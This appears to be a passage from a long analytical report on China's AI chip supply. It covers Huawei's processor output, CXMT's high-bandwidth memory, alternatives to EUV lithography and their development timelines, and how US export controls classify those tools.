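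China can afford the extra electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives a price of $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, the extra power the CloudMatrix uses because of its inefficiency costs about $155,000 a year, excluding cooling, or the price of eight Ascend 950DTs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* notes that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has, so a design that wastes power makes sense there. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes an AI campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts.

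But more processors require more wafers and memory, which are harder to obtain than power. The processors also have to exchange data. Huawei plans systems of 8,192 processors, and Epoch AI notes that their network can't let all of them communicate at full speed at once, so software has to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring processors. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them, but thinks they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost.

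Larger packages have a similar drawback. Huawei's Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, is meant to be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20%. Unless the design also improves, each processor would need about 3.3 times as much silicon, so each wafer would yield far fewer processors. A larger package also wastes more good chips if it fails. Huawei has since brought the next model, the 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread from manufacturing to AI processors* (Ma, 2026). The earlier launch gives Huawei better processors sooner but does not increase its supply of wafers.

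Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and it starts from denser chips. To compare total output, Epoch AI converts each company's processors into an equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia processor introduced in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million processors to about 23 million. Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

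### Horinger and Colossus 2

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips would fill Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out the mix of chips from Huawei's sales. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a wide 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

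The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's cost at $6.4 billion and the power its computers use at 170 MW. At 14 times Horinger's scale, a Chinese match for Colossus 2 would cost about $90 billion, use about 2,400 MW and need nearly 1.6 million processors. China could supply the power and perhaps the money, but the processors would slightly exceed Huawei's entire output for 2026.

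By August, the Horinger site alone had used about 11% of the 910Cs sold. Other companies are building too. DeepSeek plans a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). The cluster would be about the size of Horinger, measured in H100 equivalents, and would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

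### How much output would matter

The answer depends on what the state wants the chips for. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that export controls are really about advanced AI and the computing power it requires. It says training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 processors and training the largest models could take millions by 2030. Horinger already has more than four times as many processors as GPT-4 needed, but a state that wanted to train those later models would need far more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts more weight on total computing power, arguing that even if Chinese models match American ones, as it expects, the country with more computing power would gain more from using AI across its economy.

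*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a more concrete benchmark. It warns that exporting three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 could let it build some of the world's largest AI data centres and help its laboratories close the gap with American ones. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips would have roughly 3.4 times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Producing that much computing power would take about 27,000 wafers a month at the yields assumed above. If Patel and colleagues are right, SMIC may already have that capacity and would need no new lithography method.

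CFR thinks Huawei is very unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, and argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That seems too strong. A hundred times Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 88 million H100s, close to what Epoch AI projects for Nvidia in 2028. CFR may be starting from a much lower figure. A hundredfold increase is implausible anyway, but Beijing reportedly aims for 100,000 advanced wafers within one or two years and another 500,000 by 2030, according to Nikkei sources cited by TrendForce. With 2026 designs and yields, Huawei would need about 210,000 wafers a month to match Nvidia's 2026 output, and about 900,000 a month to match the nearly 100 million H100s projected for 2028.

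Ahmad and Wagner argue that Chinese chips can matter strategically without matching TSMC's, if they are good enough for phones, networks, security-sensitive work and running AI models that others have already trained. SMIC has probably met much of that standard with DUV alone. An alternative to EUV would matter more for meeting higher standards, mainly by making chips denser, since Epoch AI expects weak processors to become a growing part of Huawei's problem by 2028 as Chinese memory production expands.

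## Could these methods supply the memory that AI chips need?

An AI processor needs memory chips beside it, and Patel and colleagues think a shortage of these chips holds Huawei back more than printing processors does. A processor that generates text has to read much of the AI model from memory at every step, so slow memory leaves it idle. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the wait by using many more connections than ordinary memory. One stack of HBM3E, a recent generation, has 1,024 data connections that each carry about 9.2 gigabits a second, or nearly 1,200 gigabytes a second in total. A standard channel of DDR5, the memory in ordinary servers, carries about 51 gigabytes a second.

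### From DRAM dies to a stack

HBM consists of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips, or dies, stacked on top of each other. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which a transistor connects to the wiring. A memory maker builds a stack roughly as follows:

1. It makes DRAM dies on a wafer, printing the cells and their wiring layer by layer.
2. An etching tool cuts thousands of holes into each die, about 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep. The maker lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between dies.
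3. It glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds it down from 775 micrometres to 50 or less, which exposes the lower ends of the vias.
4. It tests the dies, cuts them apart and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die that communicates with the processor.
5. It bonds the stack with heat, so that small metal bumps join each via to the one below, and fills the gaps.

Only the first step needs fine lithography. A 5-micrometre via is about 130 times as wide as the finest line an immersion scanner can print, so a very old scanner can pattern it. The later steps are difficult for mechanical reasons, since thin dies warp and crack, and one bad joint can ruin a whole stack. Better lithography tools would not solve these problems.

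### Why memory forgives defects

DRAM suits multipatterning and its alternatives better than logic does. Most of a DRAM die consists of identical cells, where word lines (which select a row) cross bit lines (which carry the data). SAQP and self-assembly are good at making regular patterns like these. A DRAM die also has fewer irregular layers than a processor.

DRAM makers also add spare rows and columns. If a test finds a faulty cell, the maker permanently redirects its address to a spare. The table applies the yield formula to a 1.2 cm² DRAM die, assuming that cells cover half of the die and that the spares can fix every defect in that half.

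| Fatal defects per cm² | Full-field processor | DRAM die without spares | DRAM die with spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 70% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 30% | 55% |

The last column is optimistic because a die can run out of spares, and a large particle can destroy more rows than the die can replace. But most of the advantage over a full-field processor comes from the die's small size, which helps even without repairs.

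Spares do little to compensate for overlay errors. Each capacitor needs a contact that lands between word lines and bit lines on other layers. If part of one layer is misaligned, thousands of neighbouring cells shift by almost the same amount and may all fail together. DRAM therefore needs overlay nearly as tight as advanced logic does.

NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, is easier to print than DRAM because its makers stack hundreds of layers of cells on one wafer and can leave the cells fairly wide. But flash takes far longer to read and wears out with repeated writing, so HBM uses DRAM. Good results with flash are therefore only indirect evidence that a method could make HBM.

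### How far DRAM has gone without EUV

All three leading DRAM makers now use EUV. Samsung used it for five layers of the 14 nm-class DRAM it began mass-producing in 2021, and SK hynix adopted it the same year. Micron waited until its 1γ process, introduced in 2025. Micron has built both HBM3E and the newer HBM4 on its previous process, 1β, which relies on immersion multipatterning. A memory maker can therefore reach the current HBM generation without EUV if it can do everything else as well as Micron.

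China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), is following the same route. According to a post on SemiWiki, the strips of silicon that hold the transistors in its fourth-generation process, G4, have a pitch of 29.8 nm, which requires quadruple patterning with an immersion scanner. The word lines and bit lines, at 41.7 and 47.9 nm, need only double patterning. The post equates G4 with a generation that the three leaders had already replaced, and puts CXMT about three years behind.

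In early 2025, DIGITIMES reported that TechInsights expected samples of the next process, G5, in the second half of 2026, but thought yield might be a problem because advanced DRAM still needed EUV. CXMT announced mass production that September, according to Zhang and Tao (2026), in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*. They give a half-pitch of 11.95 nm for the strips of silicon, made by SAQP, which is a pitch of 23.9 nm. SAQP starts from a pattern with four times the final pitch, or 95.6 nm, which the scanner can print comfortably in one exposure.

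If the rest of the cell shrank in proportion, G4's nominal feature size of 16 nm would fall to about 12.8 nm in G5. That is within the 12 to 14 nm range that SemiWiki's post gives for the leaders' processes when CXMT launched G4. About 55% more cells would fit in the same area, which is consistent with CXMT's claim of at least 50% more dies per wafer. CXMT hasn't published G5's yield. The first G5 products are for phones and other portable devices.

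Avoiding EUV may be making CXMT's memory more expensive. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) puts CXMT's cost per bit for DDR5 more than 30% above that of the three leaders. However, the comparison predates G5, and an older process would raise costs regardless of the lithography used.

### Nanoimprint trials in memory

Memory makers have been nanoimprint's main prospective customers because their chips tolerate its defects better. Imprinting ten layers at Canon's worst defect reading would leave about 84% of repairable DRAM dies working, as in the table's first row. Spare cells can also cover a flaw that a damaged template prints in every field, as long as the flaw is small and lies among the memory cells.

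Even so, Micron and the flash maker Kioxia complained about defects after testing Canon's tool. Koch and Patel reviewed two years of the companies' conference talks and saw no sign that yearly progress would make the tool ready for advanced chips. They also say Canon's alignment marks are too large and waste wafer area. South Korean press reports from 2023 said SK hynix had also tested a Canon machine for flash, and suggested production around 2025. None of the three companies is publicly known to sell memory made this way.

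Overlay is a harder problem in DRAM. Sreenivasan's rule limits overlay error to a quarter of the half-pitch, or about 3 nm for G5's finest layer. Canon's average error of 2.4 nm would meet that limit, but the error at the worst point on its best wafer was 6.3 nm. Micron's Iwaki thought nanoimprint could reach a 40 nm pitch, which would be fine enough for G4's word lines and bit lines. But CXMT already makes those with double patterning, so nanoimprint would save it fewer steps than it could save SMIC on a layer that takes four exposures.

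### CXMT's HBM in late 2026

CXMT shows what patient state funding can achieve in chipmaking. According to Wang and colleagues, the company, founded in 2016, licensed patents from Polaris Innovations, which had bought those of Qimonda, a bankrupt German DRAM maker. It also hired experienced engineers from Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Hefei's investment funds supported it for nearly a decade. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025 but still had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan. By the second quarter of 2026 it had 10% of world DRAM revenue.

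HBM is a much smaller part of CXMT's business. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities. Two months later, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), citing people familiar with the plans, reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production to begin within two months. The earlier report may have been about those samples. In late November, no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026).

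Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. One source said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's previous generation, HBM3, in tests. Some of the yield loss probably comes from stacking. If each of the eight good dies in a stack has a 4% chance of failing during assembly, 72% of stacks work, but if the chance is 16%, only 25% do. CXMT's yield could therefore be this low even if all its DRAM dies were good, in which case better lithography would not raise it.

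### The US control on HBM

Chinese companies need domestic HBM because the US has restricted imports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the US control list that December. The control applies to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A 120 mm² HBM3E stack delivers nearly five times that, and even much older stacks exceed the limit. A licence exception allows some sales. The control also covers Korean-made HBM through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with US technology. Exporters had until 31 December to comply, which gave Chinese buyers four weeks to stock up.

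The same rule tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and changed the definition of advanced DRAM. CXMT is turning to custom DRAM because US sanctions block its access to HBM tools, according to *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026). Restricting the machines that etch, fill and bond the vias could limit HBM output even if CXMT had all the DRAM dies it needed. Chinese toolmakers are relatively strong in etching and deposition, so this barrier may not last as long as the one around EUV.

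Some foreign HBM still reaches China. Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers were buying it through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times more. Downing notes that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a supplier, so China may be able to get more HBM than CXMT makes.

### Is memory or logic the tighter limit?

A rough calculation in wafers suggests that it is memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Suppose each needs six HBM stacks of eight dies, for 144 gigabytes in total, and a fifth of the finished processors fail in packaging, as in the earlier estimate for logic. At 500 DRAM dies per wafer, and leaving out the base dies, the wafer requirements are:

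| Part | Share that works | Wafers needed a month | Estimated Chinese capacity a month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | As in the earlier example, 0.2 defects per cm² | 8,000 | Under 20,000 to 60,000, for all customers |
| HBM at CXMT's yield | 25% | 60,000 | About 30,000 by the end of the year |
| HBM at SK hynix's yield | 70% | 21,000 | About 30,000 by the end of the year |

The HBM capacity figure is a forecast Wang and colleagues made in June. "Limited production" suggests that actual output is far lower. At a 25% yield, 30,000 wafers a month would supply memory for half of Huawei's processors and leave nothing for its rivals. At 70%, the same wafers would supply more than enough for Huawei, so raising the yield to that level would help more than doubling capacity would.

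Prices also suggest that HBM is scarce. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised its price for an Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), as HBM costs soared. That is nearly twice the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. Some of the pressure is global, since *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) finds that AI demand for HBM has caused memory shortages across many industries. But CXMT decided to start production even though it may have to scrap four in five stacks, which suggests a shortage that money alone can't relieve.

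CXMT could move more wafers to HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to have a total capacity of about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and HBM would take less than a tenth of that. Ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins than HBM, but they assume that government pressure will push CXMT to shift wafers to HBM anyway. They forecast 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a year later. The extra DRAM dies would help only if CXMT could also etch, thin and bond them.

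The supply of logic chips could then limit production more than memory does. If CXMT reached a 70% yield on 55,000 wafers a month, it could supply enough memory for about 3.9 million processors a year. Making the logic chips for those processors would take more than 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month, which exceeds Nikkei's figure for China's entire advanced output. A replacement for EUV would therefore matter little for Chinese AI chips in the next year or so, but it could matter more towards 2028 if CXMT solves its stacking problems.

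### Would vertical DRAM reduce the need for EUV?

Sohail calls CXMT's alternative to HBM "3D DRAM", a term that covers several designs. One stacks finished DRAM directly on a processor, which changes the packaging but not how the maker prints the cells. Two others change the cells themselves.

The more modest design stands each transistor upright. This could shrink the DRAM cell from today's 6F² to 4F², where F is the nominal feature size. The maker could then match G5's density with a larger F of about 15.7 nm, close to G4's 16 nm. But the word lines and bit lines would both need a pitch of 2F, or about 31 nm. That would require quadruple patterning, which is harder than the double patterning G4's lines need.

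Stacking the cells in layers, as flash makers do, would help much more. A G5 cell covers about 1,000 nm². With 64 layers, a chip could match G5's density even if each cell covered 63,000 nm², a square about 250 nm on a side. An immersion scanner can print features that coarse in a single exposure. The hard part would then be growing dozens of nearly perfect layers and etching narrow, even holes through all of them. No company is known to mass-produce DRAM this way. If CXMT managed to do so, an EUV ban would hardly affect its memory, and controls on etching and deposition tools would matter much more.

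## How long does a lithography method take to reach volume production?

A new lithography method is unlikely to be ready by 2028, when processors could again limit China's AI chip production more than memory does. Immersion lithography took about five years to go from the laboratory to volume production, EUV took 34, and several other methods never reached it.

| Method | First laboratory pattern | First full-size machine | First machine for customers | First volume product |
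|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | about 2002 | 2004 | 2004 | about 2007 |
| EUV | 1985 | 2006 | 2010 | 2019 |
| Nanoimprint | 1996 | by 2017 | by 2023 | None known in advanced chips |
| Directed self-assembly | late 1990s | 2012 (imec's 300 mm line) | Runs on ordinary coating tools | None known in logic |
| Multi-beam mask writing | about 2011 | about 2014 | about 2016 | late 2010s (masks) |
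| X-ray proximity printing | early 1970s | – | – | None; Canon gave up in 2001 |
| Electron projection | about 1990 | – | – | None; Nikon gave up in 2005 |
| Mapper's direct write | 2008 | 2015 | 2017, for demonstrations | None; bankrupt in 2018 |

*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) is the main source for EUV and its abandoned rivals. Mapper's dates come from *Mapper*, a translated blog post on prog.world that is detailed but less reliable.

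### Why EUV took 34 years

EUV lithography achieved fine resolution decades before it reached volume production. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telecoms company NTT made the first line pattern in 1985. Kinoshita (2005) recalls that when he presented it the next year, the audience treated it as "a big fish story". According to *EUV Lithography*, this first demonstration had a resolution of 4 micrometres, and AT&T reached 50 nm in 1990. Resolution improved 80-fold in about five years, but volume production took another 29 years.

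Much of that time went into developing the light source. The American research consortium EUV LLC, which Intel led from 1997, started with six candidate sources and compared them every six months. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, the tin plasma source ASML now uses initially ranked last. Getting enough power out of it took longer still. ASML designed its 2010 machine for a 100 W source, but in 2012 the sources still produced only 7 to 10 W, which delayed production trials. By 2018 they had reached 250 W.

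In the mid-2000s, engineers also still lacked defect-free masks, durable mirrors, and a sensitive resist that could print sharp features. VerWey quotes a keynote speaker who predicted in 2005 that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV."

Some of the delay had little to do with engineering. The industry's roadmap had called for a new method by 2005, but chipmakers kept finding ways to extend DUV, which made EUV less urgent. The US Department of Energy also stopped funding its EUV programme in the mid-1990s, and Intel had to step in with funding. A state that badly needed the machine could avoid delays like these.

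The largest EUV commitments VerWey lists add up to about $9 billion. Intel approved $200 million in 1992, and from 1997 it and its partners put $250 million into national laboratories. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC together committed $6 billion to ASML, which then offered $2.5 billion for the light-source maker Cymer. The total is only a rough guide to EUV's cost, because it includes money that bought ASML shares and Cymer's existing laser business and leaves out most of ASML's own research spending.

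### Why immersion was quick

Immersion lithography let chipmakers keep almost all of their existing technology. ASML's first immersion machine, the XT:1250i of 2004, was an adapted dry scanner. It used the same 193 nm lasers and kind of mask, and the resists needed only modest changes. Engineers had to stop bubbles and stray droplets from spoiling the pattern, but they could work on those problems in factories that were otherwise running normally.

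Even so, immersion took much longer to become accurate enough for 7 nm chips. The AI Futures Project dates ASML's first 7 nm-capable immersion scanner to 2015 and TSMC's commercial 7 nm production to 2018, 11 and 14 years after the XT:1250i. A method's first volume product can therefore come a decade before the method is good enough for AI-grade logic.

The number of new parts each method needed seems to explain much of the difference in how long immersion and EUV took to reach volume production. Self-assembly has been slow even though it needs only new materials and an extra baking step, because its defects have been hard to eliminate. Nanoimprint has problems with both defects and template wear, and customers are still testing it 30 years after its invention.

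### The methods that never arrived

The average development time of successful methods is too optimistic a guide, because it leaves out the methods that failed. In 1997 an American industry task force judged X-ray proximity printing, electron projection and ion projection the most likely successors to DUV and ranked EUV fourth, but none of its top three reached volume production.

IBM and NTT abandoned X-ray printing because they could not solve the problems of making its masks, which had to carry the pattern at full size, as nanoimprint templates do. Electron projection sent a broad beam through a mask, and Nikon dropped it when it became clear that its throughput would never compete with EUV's. Both weaknesses were visible years before the companies gave up. Low throughput would not necessarily have stopped a state that could buy more machines.

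### Mapper

The Dutch company Mapper came closest to a production machine for electron-beam direct write. It grew out of research that Pieter Kruit began at Delft University of Technology in 1998. Mapper planned a machine that would write ten wafers an hour with more than 13,000 parallel beams.

By 2008 Mapper had two laboratory prototypes. In 2012 it raised 40 million euros for a Dutch production site. It raised another 40 million from Rosnano, a Russian state investor, on the condition that it make the electron lenses in Russia. The Moscow plant opened in 2014, so a country now under export controls gained some of Mapper's manufacturing experience.

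The first industrial machine, the FLX-1200, followed in 2015. It had 66,248 beams and wrote one wafer an hour at the 28 nm class, a tenth of the target. At 0.26 nA per beam, its total current was about 17 µA, while the target required about 150 µA. By the earlier formula, a machine that diverts unwanted electrons would need 69 minutes at 17 µA to write a wafer at 100 µC/cm², which is close to the FLX-1200's speed. prog.world attributes the shortfall to an electron source that became unstable at high currents and to problems in the control electronics.

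Del Prado died in 2016, and other investors lost patience. Computable's *Mapper Lithography is failliet wellicht doorstart* (2018) reports that Mapper's accountant had warned every year that the company might not survive. The Dutch government then demanded repayment of its loans, and Mapper, which had about 270 employees, went bankrupt on 28 December 2018. In Raaijmakers's *Formula 1 system architecting*, Guido de Boer, who had worked on the machine since 2004, admits that the company did "lots of things wrong".

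Mapper's market had also shrunk. Once EUV began to work, Mapper promoted its machine for chips that each carry a unique pattern, which interested the Pentagon. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, put that market at "one tool a year at most", according to van Gerven. ASML nevertheless outbid others for Mapper's technology, and ASML (2019) said it would offer jobs to the technical staff.

The FLX-1200 might have been worth more to a sanctioned state than to commercial chipmakers. This report's example line, which processes 40,000 wafers a year, would need six of the machines to write the cuts on one layer. The main doubt is whether they would be accurate enough, since wires in 28 nm-class chips are about 45 nm wide, while the cuts in SMIC's finest layer would have to be about 32 nm wide. But a state could have paid for several more years of work on a machine that already ran. Mapper's failure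 is therefore stronger evidence about the commercial market for direct write than about what the method could do for China.

### China's immersion scanners as a test

A developer following ASML knows that tin works, so it can skip the other five light sources. It can also hire people who have built the machine before. Sources in China's EUV project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML staff. But ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV parts to anyone else, and the Chinese suppliers have much less experience.

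So far, these advantages have not made China faster than ASML was:

| Milestone | ASML | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 248 nm scanner | 1991 | 2011 (SMEE) | 20 years |
| First immersion scanners delivered | 2004 | 2026 (Aishengna) | 22 years |
| First EUV demonstration machine | 2006 | 2025 (Shenzhen) | 19 years |

ASML took 13 years to get from its first 248 nm scanner to immersion, and China took 15. If China remained 19 to 22 years behind ASML, it would have a 7 nm-capable immersion scanner between 2034 and 2037 and volume EUV production between 2038 and 2041. Three comparisons are weak evidence, but these dates are close to published forecasts.

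China's pace has been uneven, however. The government backed SMEE from its founding in 2002, and a second national programme followed in 2008. SMEE sold about $50 million worth of its 248 nm tool before dropping it for lack of interest. It built a prototype 193 nm dry scanner in 2011 but never achieved sustained sales. In late 2023 a shareholder claimed that SMEE had a 28 nm machine, then withdrew the claim. Tom's Hardware reports that a government contract in December 2025, widely taken as a breakthrough, was for a 110 nm machine.

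Progress then sped up. Yuliangsheng, reportedly founded in 2022, had a prototype immersion scanner in trials at SMIC by 2025. It aimed to start mass production in 2027 at the earliest, but Aishengna, which absorbed its team, began making scanners in 2026. Experienced staff and Huawei's involvement probably helped. Chipmakers also became more willing to try domestic scanners. In 2023, a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to run one. SMIC had little reason to do so while it could buy freely from ASML.

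This suggests that urgency and public money achieve little until a factory is willing to use a machine in production. Export controls slow a follower by blocking parts, but they also give it customers. The effect on customers now looks strong for immersion scanners, but it may be weaker for EUV, where the missing mirrors are a bigger obstacle than reluctant buyers.

The shortage of parts could still slow the immersion programme. Beijing RSLaser's prototype 193 nm laser suits 65 and 90 nm-class scanners, generations behind what 28 nm immersion needs. Aishengna may be using foreign lasers. If so, its first machines are a poor guide to how quickly it could build dozens more.

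### Could AI shorten these times?

The AI Futures Project thinks AI could help a follower, though it considers the size of the effect very uncertain. Coding agents can already help write the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine runs on. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. But much of the work still consists of testing materials and processes.

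Suppose a lithography programme would normally take ten years, and AI makes design, software and analysis ten times faster but leaves physical work unchanged. The programme would take 5.5 years if design, software and analysis account for half of the original time, and nearly eight if they account for a quarter. Lithography is probably closer to the second case, because engineers have to polish mirrors, run light sources for months and wait for test wafers. Robotics could eventually speed up some of this physical work too. AI might therefore bring the later dates for a Chinese EUV machine forward by a few years, but it is unlikely to bring volume production into the 2020s.

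### Dates for each route

Published forecasts mostly cover scanners. The AI Futures Project gives a range of 2032 to 2038 for 7 nm-capable immersion scanners, and expects Chinese EUV machines for 5 nm chips to enter large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2044. UBS expects immersion scanners sooner but also thinks EUV is unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China and predicts fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Volume production could still come much later, since ASML had pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006 to 2019.

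The ranges below are inferences from the development histories above, not published forecasts. They assume export controls on China stay roughly as they are today. A "working chip" is a 7 nm-class or denser processor with at least one critical layer made by the method. "Useful volume" means enough for about a million full-field processors a year.

| Route | First working chip | Limited production | Useful volume |
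|---|---|---|---|
| DUV multipatterning on ASML scanners | Done | Done | Already reached or close |
| The same on Chinese scanners | 2027–2030 | 2029–2033 | 2031–2037 |
| Chinese EUV, tin plasma | 2028–2032 | 2032–2037 | 2035–2042 |
| Electron-beam cuts on one or two layers | 2027–2031 | 2031–2036 | 2034–2041 |
| Electron-beam writing of whole layers | 2027–2031 | 2032–2040 | After 2040, if ever |
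| Nanoimprint on one layer | 2028–2033 | 2032–2038 | After 2035, if ever |
| Self-assembly on a DUV guide | 2027–2031 | 2030–2036 | After 2033, if ever |
| EUV from a storage ring | 2033–2040 | After 2038 | After 2040, if ever |

The EUV range starts earlier than the AI Futures Project's because a state could use machines that no commercial chipmaker would accept. A research centre in New York State made the first EUV test chips on an ASML machine in 2008. ASML shipped its first production system five years later, and commercial products followed six years after that. If China made its first EUV chip in 2030, which people close to the country's EUV project consider realistic, then at the same pace it would have slow but usable machines in 2035 and commercial ones in 2041.

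A laboratory could announce a chip made with electron beams at almost any time, because a research machine with a 1 nA beam could write the cuts on one layer of a single full-field processor in about 12 hours. The date of a first chip is therefore very little help in predicting when volume production will start. Making chips in useful volume would require a machine at least as fast as Mapper's and more accurate. Mapper took seven years to get from prototypes to the FLX-1200, and no Chinese group is publicly known to have a comparable prototype. If one had a prototype by 2027 and kept Mapper's pace, its first full-size machine would arrive in 2034.

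The nanoimprint and self-assembly ranges are the least certain, because neither method has a record of steady progress on its main problem. A durable template could make nanoimprint usable within a few years, and a tenfold drop in polymer defects could do the same for self-assembly, since a factory could adopt either method one layer at a time. The storage ring is at a much earlier stage. Tom's Hardware describes Tsinghua's design, with a ring 100 to 150 metres around, as still an academic project.

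## Which alternative lithography tools do export controls already cover?

Most alternatives to EUV are years from making chips in useful numbers, but US export controls already list several of the machines. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the current text of the US list, groups chipmaking equipment under codes. Code 3B001 covers the most sensitive machines, and sellers need a licence to export the lithography tools it lists to any buyer in China. Code 3B993 covers machines that help make advanced chips but also have ordinary uses, so sellers need a licence only for certain buyers and uses. Code 3B991 covers simpler equipment, which can usually go to China without a licence.

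The table shows how the list treats each method when the goods leave from the United States.

| Method | Entry | What the entry covers | Which Chinese buyers need a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, 11.2 nm or X-ray scanners | 3B001.f.1 | Wavelengths below 193 nm | All |
| Nanoimprint tools | 3B001.f.2 | Features of 45 nm or less | All |
| Nanoimprint tools | 3B001.f.5 | Overlay better than 1.5 nm | All |
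| Nanoimprint tools | 3B993.f.2 | Overlay between 1.5 and 4.0 nm | Certain buyers and uses |
| Mask writers | 3B001.f.3 | Beam under 65 nm wide with placement error under 17 nm, or overlay error under 23 nm | All |
| Electron-beam direct write | 3B001.f.4 | Beam of 15 nm or less, or overlay error under 27 nm | All |
| Electron projection through a mask | 3B991.b.2.g | Patterns finer than 2.5 micrometres | Usually none |
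| Helium-atom beams | None | – | Usually none |
| Self-assembly polymers | None | – | Usually none |

The last three rows include "usually" because separate rules restrict end uses. An exporter who knows that US goods are going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips needs a licence even if the goods aren't on the list.

### Light and X-rays

The first entry would cover Substrate's X-ray tool and the Russian 11.2 nm proposal as well as ASML's EUV machines. 3B001 also covers "specially designed" components, so a light source built for a scanner, like xLight's, would probably count. A standard laser or magnet that other industries also buy probably would not.

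For longer wavelengths, the list calculates a machine's resolution using the Rayleigh formula with a fixed value of k1, the process factor. A machine meets the resolution test if the result is 45 nm or less. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, a distributor's copy of an older US list, sets k1 at 0.35, which gives 50 nm for an immersion scanner, too high to meet the test. The current value of 0.25 gives 35.7 nm, so immersion scanners now meet it. Those with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less fall under 3B001, and those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm fall under 3B993.

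The list also covers upgrades. Entry 3B993 includes parts designed to raise a listed scanner's hourly output by more than 1%. Other entries cover kits that improve both the resolution and the overlay of an immersion scanner. Self-assembly would not count as such a kit, because the resolution formula depends only on the scanner's wavelength and aperture, which the polymer does not change.

### Where Canon's imprint tool falls

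Canon's tool prints 14 nm lines, so it easily meets the 45 nm test. Its published overlay of 4 nm or less also places it in 3B993.f.2, at the upper edge, and Resnick's newer figures of 2.2 and 2.4 nm are well inside that range. Canon would have to get below 1.5 nm to enter the stricter overlay entry, 3B001.f.5. (A tool at exactly 1.5 nm would fall into neither.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security created the two overlay entries in December 2024. It put machines designed specifically for advanced chips, or used only to make them, in 3B001. It decided that the machines in 3B993 did not warrant "nationwide license requirements or a presumption of denial". A seller needs a licence for 3B993 machines when the buyer is marked on the Bureau's Entity List, a register of restricted foreign buyers, for its role in advanced chipmaking. The end-use rules can also require a licence.

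The list defines overlay for scanners as how well a machine aligns a pattern to a layer it printed itself, but for imprint tools it gives only "overlay accuracy" without specifying a test. Canon measured its 2.4 nm overlay on layers printed by an immersion scanner, and an imprint tool might align better to its own layers. The choice of test could therefore determine which rules apply to a tool near the 1.5 nm boundary.

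### Electron beams and atoms

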